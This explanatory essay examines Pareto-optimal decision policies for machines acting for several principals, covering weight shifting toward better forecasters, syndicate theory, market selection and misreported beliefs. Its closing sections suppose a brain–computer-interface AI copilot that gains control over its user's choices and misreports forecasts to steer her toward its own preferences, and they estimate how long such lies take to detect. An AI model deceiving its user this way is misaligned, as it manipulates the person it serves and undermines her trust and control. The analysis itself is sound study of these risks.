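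The policy must also be binding. Both partners accept it based on what they expect at the start, but the robot carries it out after the policy has begun to give one of them less weight, and that partner may want to leave. Critch and Russell point out that real owners usually remain part of the robot's environment and keep some control over it, and they leave this case to future work. The model also treats the robot as separate from its surroundings, which causes problems if somebody can copy or simulate it.

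Finally, the robot needs to know both partners' beliefs and values, which they may have reasons to misreport. Suppose the couple have settled on equal starting weights and Bob has honestly given a red cake a probability of 0.1. Alice believes the probability is 0.9 but reports 0.5. If the cake is red, the ratio of her weight to Bob's is 0.5 to 0.1, so she still gets all of it. If it is green, the ratio is 0.5 to 0.9, which gives her 36% of the weight, just enough for the robot to split the cake. The lie raises Alice's expected utility from 27 to 29 by her real beliefs and lowers Bob's from 27 to 18 by his.

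Even under all these assumptions, the theorem does not determine which Pareto-optimal policy the couple should choose. One such policy gives Alice the whole cake whatever its colour, and only Bob's outside option stops her from insisting on it.

### A robot on a frozen lake

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, programmed a robot of this kind and ran it in a simple simulation. They adapted FrozenLake, a standard test environment in which a robot moves north, south, east or west on a grid and receives a reward when it reaches a goal. When the ice is slippery, each move has a 0.2 probability of failing and leaving the robot on a different neighbouring square.

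The first principal wants the robot to reach goal 1 and believes that every move succeeds. The second wants it to reach goal 2 and believes that the ice is slippery. The robot always knows where it is, so it is uncertain only about which principal's model is right. Desai and colleagues computed its policy with a standard planning method, using a sample of 331 possible divisions of weight between the principals, and then ran the policy in each of the two worlds.

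In the world where moves always succeed, the robot first heads for goal 2 in the top-right corner. By the ninth frame, after eight successful moves in a row, it turns downward towards goal 1. The first principal was certain that all eight moves would succeed, while the second gave this a probability of 0.8⁸, or about 0.17. The first principal's weight has therefore grown about sixfold relative to the second's.

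In the slippery world, the robot's first move fails. Because the first principal's model gave this failure a probability of zero, that principal's weight drops to zero immediately and permanently, and the robot heads for goal 2.

Desai and colleagues also estimated the reward that the losing principal would expect at each point on the robot's path, by averaging the rewards from 100 simulations in the world that this principal believed in. In the first run, the second principal's estimate stays high until the ninth frame and falls sharply once the robot turns. In the other run, the first principal's estimate collapses as soon as its weight reaches zero.

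NIPS 2018 accepted the paper and published the reviews alongside it. The reviewers were more impressed by the idea than by the test. One said the paper was in some sense "conceptually genius". Another asked for more experiments and a more significant application. The third noted that the grid has very few states and that both principals' models let the robot observe everything, although the theory was written for robots that can't. This reviewer also objected to the name "reinforcement learning", because the robot plans with models it has from the start and doesn't learn from rewards.

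The theorem has a proof and doesn't depend on the two runs. The runs show that existing planning software can find such a policy on a small grid and that the shift can produce a sudden change of direction. They don't show whether anyone could compute the policy for a household robot or for a system that two countries share. The losing principals are also simulated, and each keeps believing its own model whatever happens, so we can't infer from their falling estimates what a real person would do.

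One reviewer doubted that people would insist on Pareto optimality, since they often prefer a fair arrangement to a Pareto-optimal one that favours somebody else. The cake bet favours neither partner in advance, but it leaves one of them with nothing, and a couple might well prefer to split the cake. They could include a dislike of unequal results in their utilities, which would make the bet less attractive. Another reviewer thought that principals would want to supply accurate models, which would remove the problem of cheating, but Alice's lie about the cake is a counterexample.

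### Wilson's syndicates

Economists had used a similar rule for sharing money almost fifty years earlier, though the reviewers considered the result new and Critch and Russell know of no earlier work on sequential decisions for principals with different beliefs. In *The theory of syndicates*, Wilson (1968) studied groups that make a joint decision under uncertainty and share the payoff, and whose members may differ in their beliefs and attitudes to risk. Wilson asked when such a group has a probability function and a utility function of its own, so that its Pareto-optimal decisions satisfy Savage's axioms.

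Gollier (2003), in *Who should we believe?*, states the condition for sharing money efficiently. In each state, the following product must be the same for every member:

weight · the member's probability of the state · the member's marginal utility

Marginal utility is the value of a little more money to someone who already has a given share. Critch multiplies the first two factors together after an observation. Because of these factors, each member gets more money in the states they considered more likely than the others did.

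Suppose Alice and Bob have equal weights and £100 to share, and each one's utility is the logarithm of their share. Marginal utility is then 1 divided by the share. If the cake is red, the condition is 0.9 / (Alice's share) = 0.1 / (Bob's share), so Alice gets £90 and Bob gets £10. If it is green, Alice gets £10 and Bob gets £90. Each partner's fraction of the £100 equals their weight after the observation.

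The couple now chooses between investments whose total payoff depends on the colour. Alice always receives 90% of the total if the cake is red and 10% if it is green, and Bob receives the rest. Since the logarithm of a fixed percentage of the total is the logarithm of the total plus a constant, both partners value the total in the same way. They differ only in their beliefs, so the pair can act as one coherent agent with logarithmic utility and a probability of 0.5 for each colour. Amershi and Stoeckenius work through a similar example in *Wilson's Theory of Syndicates Revisited* (1981).

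This depends on the pair's attitudes to risk. Amershi and Stoeckenius also consider a pair in which the second person's utility is the square root of money. Suppose the first person considers two states equally likely, while the second considers one twice as likely as the other. For one such pair of states, the group trades off money between them as if the odds were 1.38 to 1 when it has 2 units to share, and 1.74 to 1 when it has 20, so no single probability fits both cases. As the total grows, the second person bears more of the risk, and the group's odds move towards that person's.

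Gollier shows that, in general, the more willing a member is to take risks relative to the rest of the group, the more that member's beliefs influence the group's decisions. A member whom the others fully insure has no influence, which seems right because that member has nothing at stake. Linear pooling is efficient only if everyone has logarithmic utility. Geometric pooling is efficient only if everyone has the same utility function and their caution about a given sum doesn't depend on how rich they are. For people who share money in this way, the choice between linear and geometric pooling therefore depends on their attitudes to risk as well as on how well each rule handles evidence.

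Wilson concluded that a group whose members have different beliefs acts like one coherent individual exactly when, in each state, every member's share is a straight-line function of the total. Amershi and Stoeckenius (1983), in *The Theory of Syndicates and Linear Sharing Rules*, corrected this by showing that straight-line sharing is sufficient but not always necessary. In their draft's counterexample, a third person joins the two with logarithmic utilities. This person has square-root utility and holds exactly the pair's averaged beliefs. Because the pair already acts as one person with those beliefs, all three can act as one, as in Harsanyi's case, although their shares are no longer straight-line functions of the total. Amershi and Stoeckenius show that straight-line sharing is necessary if every subgroup must also be able to act as one individual.

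*A Pareto-Optimal Dividend Policy* (Wilson, 1967) had already considered a sequence of decisions. Wilson found a special case in which a group that pays itself dividends over time acts like an individual whose beliefs and attitudes to risk can be calculated from the members' with explicit formulas. Critch's 2017 theorem is more general. The agents can value anything that happens to the environment, not just their own share of a payoff, and the machine can keep observing and acting for any fixed number of steps. The theorem also doesn't require the machine to behave like an individual with state-independent values.

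### Accepting a policy without accepting its choices

The bet is consistent with Lee and colleagues' result that two agents can't both gain from pooling when there are only two outcomes. The cake has only two possible colours, but Alice and Bob care about who gets it, not what colour it is, and each evaluates the policy with their own probabilities instead of the group's.

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) considers when a principal should let an agent with different beliefs and values decide on the principal's behalf. If the principal prefers to delegate in every decision problem under consideration, the principal must come to agree with the agent's preferences on learning the agent's beliefs and values. Alice's consent to the bet requires much less agreement. If the cake is green, she will still think she should have at least half. She accepts a policy that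 gives all of a green cake to Bob because she considers a green cake unlikely and gets the whole cake if it is red.

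## How fast the weight moves and what it rewards

A dark sky changed the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's from 1:2 to 3:4. A household robot makes thousands of observations, and each one multiplies the ratio by the probability Alice gave it divided by the probability Bob gave it. Over enough observations, even a slightly better forecaster can end up with almost all the weight.

### Adding up the evidence

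Many small factors are hard to keep track of, so it helps to take logarithms. Each observation o then adds a *log-likelihood ratio*:

log(w_A / w_B) after = log(w_A / w_B) before + log(P_A(o) / P_B(o))

P_A(o) and P_B(o) are the probabilities that the partners give to the observation in light of what the robot has already seen.

Suppose the local train is late on 70% of mornings, independently of other mornings, and the robot notes whether it is late. Every morning, Alice gives a 70% chance that it will be late and Bob gives 50%. In natural logarithms, a late train adds log(0.7/0.5) = 0.336 to the log of the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's, and an on-time train adds log(0.3/0.5) = −0.511. This log ratio therefore rises by an average of 0.7 · 0.336 − 0.3 · 0.511 = 0.082 per morning.

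This average is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* of Bob's forecast from the truth. If p gives the true probabilities and q gives a forecast, the divergence is

D(p, q) = sum over outcomes o of p(o) · log(p(o) / q(o))

A forecast's divergence is zero if the forecast is correct and positive otherwise. If Alice and Bob are both wrong, Alice's average gain is Bob's divergence minus hers.

Starting from even weights, Alice leads by 99:1 once the log ratio reaches log 99, or about 4.6. Dividing this by her average gain gives the average time the shift takes.

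| Bob's forecast | Alice's average gain per morning | Mornings until Alice leads by 99:1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0823 | 56 |
| 60% | 0.0216 | 213 |
| 69% | 0.000235 | About 19,500 |

Halving Bob's error from 20 points to 10 makes the shift almost four times slower, because for small errors the divergence is roughly proportional to the square of the error. In about one in twenty runs of 56 mornings, the train happens by chance to be late so rarely that Bob ends up ahead, even though Alice's forecast is exactly right.

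The shift in weight can change decisions long before it reaches 99:1. If the couple's cake arrives, the robot gives all of it to Alice once her weight is above 2/3. If her partner says 50%, her weight passes that threshold after eight or nine mornings on average.

### Why both partners accept the shift

On a morning that starts with even weights, Alice's weight rises to 0.583 if the train is late and falls to 0.375 if it is punctual. She gives a late train a probability of 0.7, so she expects a weight of 0.7 · 0.583 + 0.3 · 0.375 = 0.521. Bob's weight becomes 0.417 or 0.625 in the same two cases, which he thinks are equally likely, so he also expects 0.521. Each expects their own weight to rise and the other's to fall. Only someone who gave a late train a probability of 0.6, the average of their forecasts, would expect no change.

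Their expectations move further apart over time. Alice expects to lead by 99:1 after 56 mornings, and Bob expects to lead by 99:1 after 53.

Alice is certain that the share of late trains will settle at 70%, and Bob is certain that it will settle at 50%, so at most one of them can be right. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, describe the same situation among traders with different fixed beliefs. Each trader gives zero probability to almost all the infinite sequences of events that any other trader considers possible, so he would give up everything in those sequences in return for more in the ones he believes in. To Alice, Bob seems to be giving away his whole say in the robot's distant future for nothing, and Bob thinks the same of her. Their agreement would not pass the no-betting test.

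### What counts as a better prediction

The robot counts every observation, even those nobody cares about. Critch and Russell compare this to a $100 bet on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. Neither bettor would base an important decision on the answer, but it determines who gets the money. Similarly, Bob can lose his say over dinner because of his forecasts about a train that neither partner takes.

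As a result, many trivial predictions can outweigh an important one. Suppose the mayor wins an election after Bob gave this a 90% chance and Alice gave it 10%. Bob's relative weight grows ninefold. But if Alice gives a 70% chance each morning that the train will be late and Bob gives 60%, a hundred mornings with 70 late trains multiply her relative weight by 8.7, which almost cancels his gain. The couple could tell the robot to ignore trains, but they would then both be turning down a bet that each expects to win.

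If neither partner is right, the one with the smaller divergence gains weight. Suppose Alice says 60% and Bob says 80%, and both are off by 10 points. Bob's divergence is 0.028 and Alice's is 0.022, because a punctual train is a bigger surprise to him. After about 700 mornings, the weights favour Alice by 99:1. An even average of their forecasts would have been exactly right, but the robot moves towards Alice's 60% instead. *The Market Organism*, a draft by Blume and Easley (2006), contains a similar result for a market whose prices average the traders' beliefs. If one trader's beliefs are closer to the truth than anyone else's, prices converge to those beliefs, even if they are wrong.

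Overconfidence reduces an agent's weight the most. Someone who says the train is 99% likely to be late is right that it will probably be late, but a partner who says 50% outweighs them 99 to 1 after about seven mornings. Someone who says 100% loses all weight the first time the train is on time, as the first principal did when the robot slipped on the frozen lake. If that principal had given slipping a probability of 0.001 instead of zero, the slip would have cut its relative weight by a factor of 200, and 24 successful moves in a row would have restored it.

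A forecaster who learns from results keeps more weight than one who doesn't. Suppose Bob starts by considering every rate of late trains from 0% to 100% equally likely, and updates by Bayes's rule. After 100 mornings with 70 late trains, Alice leads him by about 9:1. If he had kept saying 50%, she would lead by about 3,700:1. Alice still pulls ahead when Bob learns, because she knew the rate from the start, but she needs about 13,000 mornings to lead by 99:1.

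### Traders who lose their wealth

Economists have studied a similar shift in markets, where wealth plays the role of weight. In the simplest model in *The Market Organism*, traders have logarithmic utility and are equally patient. Each day they can buy tickets that pay out if an event happens and tickets that pay out if it doesn't. Each trader saves the same fraction of his wealth and divides his savings between the two kinds of ticket according to his own probabilities. The price of a ticket is the average of the traders' probabilities, weighted by wealth. When the tickets pay out, the ratio of any two traders' wealth is multiplied by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to what happened, which is exactly how the weights in the robot change.

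Blume and Easley showed in 1992 that if all traders follow the same savings rule, those with inaccurate beliefs need not lose their wealth, unless someone maximises the expected logarithm of the next period's wealth. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, let traders choose how much to save and proved that, among equally patient traders, those who predict accurately become the most prosperous and drive out the others. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended this to Pareto-optimal allocations in general, where a trader's survival depends only on beliefs and patience. Attitudes to risk don't affect survival, although they do affect how much influence a member has on the decisions of Wilson's syndicates.

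If events are independent and each trader's beliefs are fixed, a single number sums up a trader's prospects:

survival index = log(discount factor) − D(truth, trader's beliefs)

The discount factor is the value of a unit of utility in the next period relative to one now. A trader whose index is below the highest in the market ends up with nothing. Suppose Alice correctly says 70% and has a discount factor of 0.95, while Bob says 60% and has a discount factor of 0.98. Her index is −0.051 and his is −0.042, so Alice loses everything despite her correct forecast, because she consumes too much of her wealth along the way.

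These results need *complete markets*, in which traders can bet on every event, and a limit on the total there is to share. If markets are incomplete, a trader with worse beliefs can win. In Blume and Easley's example, some traders are irrationally optimistic about an asset and push up its price. Rational traders respond by saving less and consuming more, which is their best choice but eventually leaves them without wealth. *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (2008) studies investors who may be wrong about how fast the economy grows. In that setting, survival also depends on risk aversion, and even slight differences in preferences can let an investor with badly wrong beliefs dominate. If everyone has the same preferences, investors with wrong beliefs disappear in the limit, but the process is "excessively slow".

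Ties are possible too. If Alice says 60%, Bob says about 79% and they are equally patient, their indices are equal and wealth swings between them forever. With more than three possible outcomes per period, a trader can even share the highest index and still lose everything if his beliefs lie between those of other survivors, because some other trader is always doing better than he is.

### Patience shifts weight as well

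Differences in patience shift the robot's weights even if everyone agrees about the facts. In *Collective Dynamic Choice* (2011, journal version 2015), Jackson and Yariv give the example of Constantine, who has a discount factor of 0.5 per day, and Patience, who has one of 0.8. Constantine and Patience choose by adding their utilities, and whatever they choose benefits both equally.

| | 10 units on the earlier day | 15 units one day later |
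|---|---|---|
| The earlier day is today | 10 + 10 = 20 | 15 · (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5 |
| The earlier day is tomorrow | 10 · (0.5 + 0.8) = 13 | 15 · (0.25 + 0.64) = 13.35 |

Today, the pair would rather have 10 units now than 15 tomorrow, but if both options are delayed by a day, they plan to wait for the 15. If they add up their utilities again when that day comes, they will take the 10 instead. Jackson and Yariv proved that every way of combining such people's preferences violates their definition of time consistency if it respects unanimous preferences and doesn't simply copy one person. They note the similarity to Mongin's impossibility theorem, which has states in place of time periods and probabilities in place of discount factors.

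Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, reply that this definition combines two requirements: the group must carry out its plans, and it must rank possible futures by the same standard on every date. A group can meet the first if it gives up the second and multiplies each member's weight by that member's discount factor in every period. After one day, Constantine's weight is 0.5 and Patience's is 0.8. The 10 units then score 13 and the 15 units score 15 · (0.5 · 0.5 + 0.8 · 0.8) = 13.35, so the pair wait, as planned.

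In this example, each day adds log(0.8/0.5) = 0.47 to the log of the weight ratio, and after ten days the ratio is 99:1 in Patience's favor. The shift follows from what both wanted at the start, when Constantine cared mostly about the first few days, and doesn't reflect anything learned since.

Millner and Heal describe what happens if a planner resets the weights instead. The twins Ada and Bertha inherit a fortune at 60, and the planner gives each half. Ada spends most of hers within ten years, while Bertha saves. The planner then returns, judges that the sisters have equal claims to the future, and gives Ada half of what is left. Most people would think this unfair to Bertha.

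### When the loser wants out

The intuition about the twins supports keeping to the bargain, but it applies less well to a difference in beliefs. Ada has already enjoyed her money, but if Bob loses weight because he misjudged the trains, he may have received nothing in return except prospects that didn't come true.

Desai and colleagues worry that principals who no longer expect the robot to do much for them may be "tempted to end cooperation". If Bob has only 1% of the weight but still puts the chance of a late train at 50%, he has one reason to stay, which is that he expects to be level with Alice again after about 53 mornings. If he has accepted that the trains are late 70% of the time, he shares Alice's forecast and no longer expects to catch up. Harsanyi's theorem would then allow any positive weights, so his only reason to accept 1% is that he agreed to the policy.

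If either partner can reopen the bargain, they lose what they hoped to gain from it. In the cake bet, each partner expected 27. But if either can cancel the policy once the cake is on the table, they then bargain again with an outside option of no cake. Bob cancels if the cake is red and Alice cancels if it is green, so they always bargain again, and Nash's rule splits the cake. Anyone who foresees this expects only 20 at the start.

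A partial commitment preserves part of the gain. Suppose a partner who cancels gets something worth 10 instead of a new bargain. The robot can keep the loser from leaving by offering a 50% chance of half the cake, as long as the loser must decide before the draw. The loser then expects 10 and the winner expects 25. At the start, each partner expects 0.9 · 25 + 0.1 · 10 = 23.5.

The couple could avoid the problem by dividing what they own at the start and letting each partner bet with their own share, as the twins could, but not if one robot has to act for both. They could also limit how far the weights shift. If neither weight could fall below 0.34, the robot would always split the cake, and neither partner would have much reason to leave. By their own forecasts, both would be giving up 7 units for this protection. Someone who distrusts agreement based on conflicting forecasts may think the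 protection is worth that loss. *A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) makes a related argument for restricting trade when beliefs differ.

### Misreported beliefs

Alice's earlier lie about the cake worked because it understated her disagreement with Bob. The same kind of lie also helps when the couple share £100 and have logarithmic utility. When both are honest, Alice gets £90 if the cake is red and £10 if it is green.

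Suppose Alice knows what Bob believes and understates her confidence to get better odds, saying that the probability of a red cake is 0.63 instead of 0.9. She then gets about £86 if the cake is red, as she expects, which is £4 less than if she were honest. If it is green, she gets £29, which is £19 more. By her real beliefs, lying raises the value of the arrangement to her from the equivalent of a certain £72 to £77. For Bob, the value falls from £72 to £60.

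In *Strategy-proof choice of acts*, Sprumont (2016) studied rules for two agents that remove any incentive to lie about beliefs or values and that pick a Pareto-optimal outcome in every state. He proved that every such rule must pick one agent's favourite outcome in each state. Under such a rule, the robot could never split a cake or book the film, since neither is anyone's favourite.

The robot could still carry out the cake bet. For example, it might plan to give a red cake to Bob and a green one to Alice, and swap the two if both partners' reported beliefs favour a swap. Lying can only block a swap that the liar wants or allow one that the liar doesn't want. *Strategyproof Choice of Social Acts* (Bahel and Sprumont, 2020) describes the rules available to larger groups when every act is feasible. Under these rules too, each state must yield somebody's favourite outcome, though the reported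 beliefs can influence whose it is. A robot that protects against lies therefore can't choose compromises between the couple's favourite outcomes.

### Trading information before the bargain

Whether Alice and Bob can both gain from trading weight for information, as Critch suggests, depends on how the information can be used. The cake's colour doesn't affect how much either partner enjoys it, so if Bob has seen the baker's order, this knowledge can help him only by making Alice worse off. A reliable weather report, however, helps the robot make better decisions for both of them. They would have to agree in advance how much weight to trade for the report, since Alice has no reason to give up weight for one she has already heard.

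Aumann's theorem limits how long Alice and Bob can go on disagreeing once they start to talk. It applies if they have a *common prior*, meaning that they had the same probabilities before either received any private information. Suppose that their current probabilities for some event, p for Alice and q for Bob, are common knowledge. Alice's information divides the set of states that are still possible, given what is common knowledge, into pieces she can tell apart. Her probability for the event is p in every piece, so the prior gives the event probability p across the whole set. The same reasoning with Bob's information gives q. The prior gives the event only one probability across that set, so p equals q.

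Honest conversation can bring two people to this point. Suppose someone draws a ball at random from nine, numbered 1 to 9, and Alice and Bob want to know whether its number is either 3 or 4. Alice learns only whether the number is in 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. Bob learns only whether it is in 1–4, is in 5–8 or is 9. The ball is number 1.

1. Alice says 1/3. Bob can now rule out 7–9, where she would have said 0.
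2. Bob says 1/2. Alice can now rule out 5 and 6, where he would have said 0.
3. Alice says 1/3 again. If her number had been in 4–6, she would now know that it was 4 and would have said 1. Bob can therefore rule out 4.
4. Bob says 1/3, and they agree.

John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed in 1982 that such exchanges always end in agreement after finitely many rounds if each person's information distinguishes only finitely many cases. Agreement doesn't guarantee that the two have pooled everything they know. If each sees a different one of two fair coin flips, both will keep saying that the coins match with probability 1/2, though they could find out for certain by telling each other what they saw.

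As noted earlier, partners who still disagree when the robot starts must have different priors. Some philosophers and economists think that rational people with the same information should have the same beliefs. If that is right, two rational partners who had shared all their information would agree on the probability of every observation, and their weights would never move.

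## What the results imply for a human and an AI acting as one agent

Nadia is paralysed and wears a cap of electrodes. A *brain–computer interface* decodes her brain signals into movements of a robot arm, and an AI, called a *copilot*, adjusts those movements before the arm carries them out. Anyone watching sees only what the arm does, so Nadia and the copilot literally act as one agent. If the copilot can also order her meals and book her transport, it has its own forecasts and perhaps its own preferences.

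One can argue from the theorems about Alice and Bob that such an AI will end up in charge, but only some steps in that argument have been proved.

| Step | Support | What must also be true of Nadia and the AI |
|---|---|---|
| No coherent compromise respects every preference they share | Kadane and colleagues' theorem | Each has a probability function and a utility function, and they differ in both |
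| Under a Pareto-optimal policy, weight moves to whoever better predicts what the system observes | Critch's theorem | They bind themselves to such a policy, both start with some weight, and each keeps their own beliefs |
| The weight moves to the AI | Evidence about forecasting | The AI predicts this system's observations better than Nadia does |
| The AI gains control over ends as well as means | Follows from the steps above | The AI has ends that differ from hers |

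### Curry or soup

Two cafés, the Anchor and the Bell, share a cook. The café where she works that evening serves curry, and the other serves soup. Nadia and the AI have to order before they know where the cook is. Nadia prefers curry, but the AI prefers her to have soup because its training left it with a strong dislike of salty food. Both think going without dinner would be worst.

| | Nadia | The AI | Halfway between them | The AI's beliefs, Nadia's values |
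|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the cook is at the Anchor | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.2 |
| Utility of curry | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Utility of soup | 0.6 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Utility of no dinner | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected utility of the Anchor | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Expected utility of the Bell | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.92 |

Nadia and the AI both prefer the Anchor, Nadia because she expects curry and the AI because it expects soup. The halfway agent is indifferent, which is enough to violate the weak Pareto condition. Any other coherent compromise would overrule them on some choice, though perhaps not this one. The theorem holds whether or not one of the two is a machine.

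Now suppose they have agreed on a Pareto-optimal policy with equal starting weights. The system orders from the Anchor, as both want, and then learns that the cook was at the Bell. Nadia had given this a probability of 0.3 and the AI 0.8, so the AI's share of the weight rises from 50% to 73%. The next evening, both dishes are certain to be available. Nadia asks for curry, but the system orders soup, because soup has the higher weighted sum whenever the AI's share is above one half. Nadia and the AI agree on the facts this time, but the AI has more say over what she eats because it made the better prediction about where the cook was working.

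This depends on the AI starting with some weight, because the policy only multiplies that weight, and zero stays at zero however well the AI predicts. But a policy with no weight on the AI also ignores its forecasts and uses only Nadia's, because a single weight covers both beliefs and values.

Nadia also has no clear reason to agree to give the AI any weight. Alice had to offer Bob a share because he could buy his own robot, but a copilot that can't refuse to work has no such bargaining power. Its training might still give its preferences some influence without any bargain, but then Critch's theorem gives no reason to expect that influence to grow as the AI's predictions prove accurate. Nadia might come to trust a good forecaster with more and more decisions, but that would result from her psychology rather than the theorem.

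### Does the AI predict better?

Forecasting tournaments provide the best evidence on this step, and one of them uses the same measure as the theorem. The forecasting platform Metaculus compares teams by a head-to-head score. On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 × ln(p/q), where p and q are the probabilities the two teams gave to the actual outcome. Apart from the factor of 100, this is the amount an observation adds to the log of the weight ratio.

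*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores of a team of AI forecasters against a team of professionals. The last column shows how long the professionals would take, on average, to go from equal weights to a 99:1 lead, assuming every question is yes-or-no.

| Season | AI team's average score per question | Questions until the professionals lead by 99:1 |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 41 |
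| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 26 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | 23 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 368 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | About 1,770 |

The latest gap is so small compared with the variation between questions that it could easily be chance (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI.

Other comparisons put the best AI systems level with the best human forecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. In August, de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reported that five AI agents were among the top ten in a Metaculus competition that was still under way. De Neufville works with a company that makes such agents.

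The result on ForecastBench has drawn two criticisms. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the benchmark compares new AI systems with forecasts that people made in 2024. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but the institute lists the same problem among its own caveats. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, points out that half of the questions come from prediction platforms, and that forecasters see a market price for each, recorded ten days before their forecasts are due. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse on these questions than the price provided, and none did demonstrably better once Dominus corrected for the number of tests. The benchmark's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Always answering 50% would have scored 50, and submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.93.

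The theorem treats good predictions the same wherever they come from. A copilot that looks up market prices would gain weight over a user who doesn't, and would lose most of that advantage if she looked them up too.

Nadia is probably not a superforecaster, so the comparison with ordinary people matters more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* found in October 2025 that the median forecast from the public had fallen from second to 22nd place on its leaderboard within a year. AI systems have improved since. If Nadia's copilot beat her by as much as the professionals beat the AI team in the second quarter of 2025, the copilot's weight would grow from 1% to 50% after about 23 such questions.

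Forecasters in these tournaments mostly predict what will happen, but choosing an act requires knowing what would happen *if* one chose it. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the Forecasting Research Institute tested such conditional forecasts about a year earlier, and that AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to thought AI was still behind top superforecasters at this, and wouldn't guess how it compared with an average smart person. Forecasting what an act would *cause* is harder still. Researchers are using the strategy game Freeciv to measure that skill, because they can reload a saved game and change one thing.

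The tournaments also don't test whether a copilot predicts Nadia better than she predicts herself, although she is most of what it observes. Suppose she is 90% sure which of two blocks she will reach for next, and is right 90% of the time, while the AI gives each block an even chance. Each reach then adds an average of 0.37 to the log ratio in her favour, almost twice what the AI would gain from a typical question about world events in the previous example. This example doesn't fully fit the theorem, which assumes that the AI knows what Nadia believes and that neither has private information. But it shows that even if an AI predicts elections better than its user, weight can still shift to her in a system that mainly records her movements.

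### The AI's forecasts with Nadia's values

If the AI predicts better and the dinner is Nadia's, the obvious design is to combine the AI's beliefs with her values. *Assistance games* are an attempt at something like this. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell introduced them in 2016 under the name "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning". In these games, a human and a robot receive the same payoff, which depends on what the human wants. Only the human knows what that is. The robot starts with a probability for each thing she might want and learns from what she does.

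In the original game, the two players also share a model of how the world works and the same starting probabilities, so their forecasts about the cook can differ only because of private information. The game therefore doesn't settle whose forecast to use when they disagree for other reasons. A designer who always uses the AI's forecast gets the system in the last column of the table for the dinner example. That system believes the cook is at the Bell, wants curry and orders from the Bell, although both Nadia and the AI prefer the Anchor.

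If the AI has no values except Nadia's, as the assistance game assumes, then the AI, like the system, prefers the Bell, and only Nadia is overruled. The system then copies the AI's preferences, which satisfies the weak Pareto condition. If the AI has other values, the system copies neither party, so by the two-agent theorem it always violates some preference they share.

On one view that isn't a loss, because nothing can be good or bad for the AI. Its liking for soup would then be a by-product of training, and overriding it would wrong the AI no more than ignoring a satnav's route wrongs the satnav. If the Pareto condition rests on what is good for individuals, it would cover only Nadia.

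This answers any complaint on the AI's behalf, but Nadia preferred the Anchor too. If the AI is right about the cook, ordering from the Bell gets her curry on four evenings in five instead of one in five, and she may well be grateful. She may also object that a device attached to her own brain ignored her instruction because of a forecast she doesn't believe. Whether she should be grateful or object depends on whether her preference for the Anchor was a mistake about how to get curry or a decision that was hers to make, and no theorem settles that.

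Others think the AI's preferences might deserve some weight. Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argued in 2024 that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon be conscious or robustly agentic, and so matter morally for their own sake. If Nadia's copilot were such a system, leaving out its values would resemble leaving out Bob's. It would still be hard to say how much they should count. Putting every agent's preferences on a scale from 0 to 1 gives each agent equal weight, so a company that ran a million copies of the same AI could give its preferences a million times the weight of Nadia's. What is good for an AI may also differ from what it says it prefers, just as quitting may be better for Mongin's smoker. Even someone who thinks an AI might matter morally could hold that Nadia's values should decide what she eats and how her arm moves, and that the AI's interests,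 if it has any, should count in decisions about how people train and use it.

### Letting Nadia hear the forecast first

Nadia could listen to the AI's forecast before the system combines it with her values. Suppose she knows the AI's record, trusts it, and lowers her probability that the cook is at the Anchor to 0.2. She now wants to order from the Bell. The system no longer overrules her, and it violates no shared preference, because the AI still prefers the Anchor. The system still uses Nadia's values and the AI's forecast, but it gets both from Nadia because she has adopted the forecast.

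If Nadia adopts the AI's entire model of the world, including what it would predict after any observation, the two share the same beliefs, as Harsanyi assumed, and any weights they have agreed on stay fixed. If she adopts only a single forecast, their other disagreements can still shift the weights.

Nadia now depends on the AI's reports, so the AI can steer her choices through her beliefs even if its values have zero weight in the decision. Suppose only her values count, but the AI still prefers her to have soup. It believes there is a 20% chance that the cook is at the Anchor, but reports 80%. Nadia believes the report and orders from the Anchor, where the AI expects her to get soup.

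Nadia would soon notice a lie that large. If the AI told it every evening, the record would favour an honest forecast of 20% over the reported 80% by 99:1 after about six evenings. Smaller lies are much harder to catch. When the AI thinks there is a 45% chance that the cook is at the Anchor, it only has to report 51% to change her order. If it told that lie every evening, the record would take about 640 evenings to reach 99:1. Each such lie loses her only 0.04 on a scale where curry is worth 0.4 more than soup, but an AI that advises her on everything could tip many close decisions.

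Some forecasts can never be tested. Nadia can find out where the cook was, whichever café she chose. But if the AI tells her that a treatment would make her worse and she refuses it, she will never learn whether that was true. Alexander reports the least evidence about AI on conditional forecasts like this one.

An AI that has only Nadia's values, as assistance games assume, has no reason to mislead her in its forecasts. Trusting its forecasts is therefore safest in that case and riskiest when the AI has goals of its own. She could give them less weight, but she would then benefit less from the AI's accuracy. She could also compare them with those of another forecaster that has no stake in her dinner.

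### Does either of them have a utility function?

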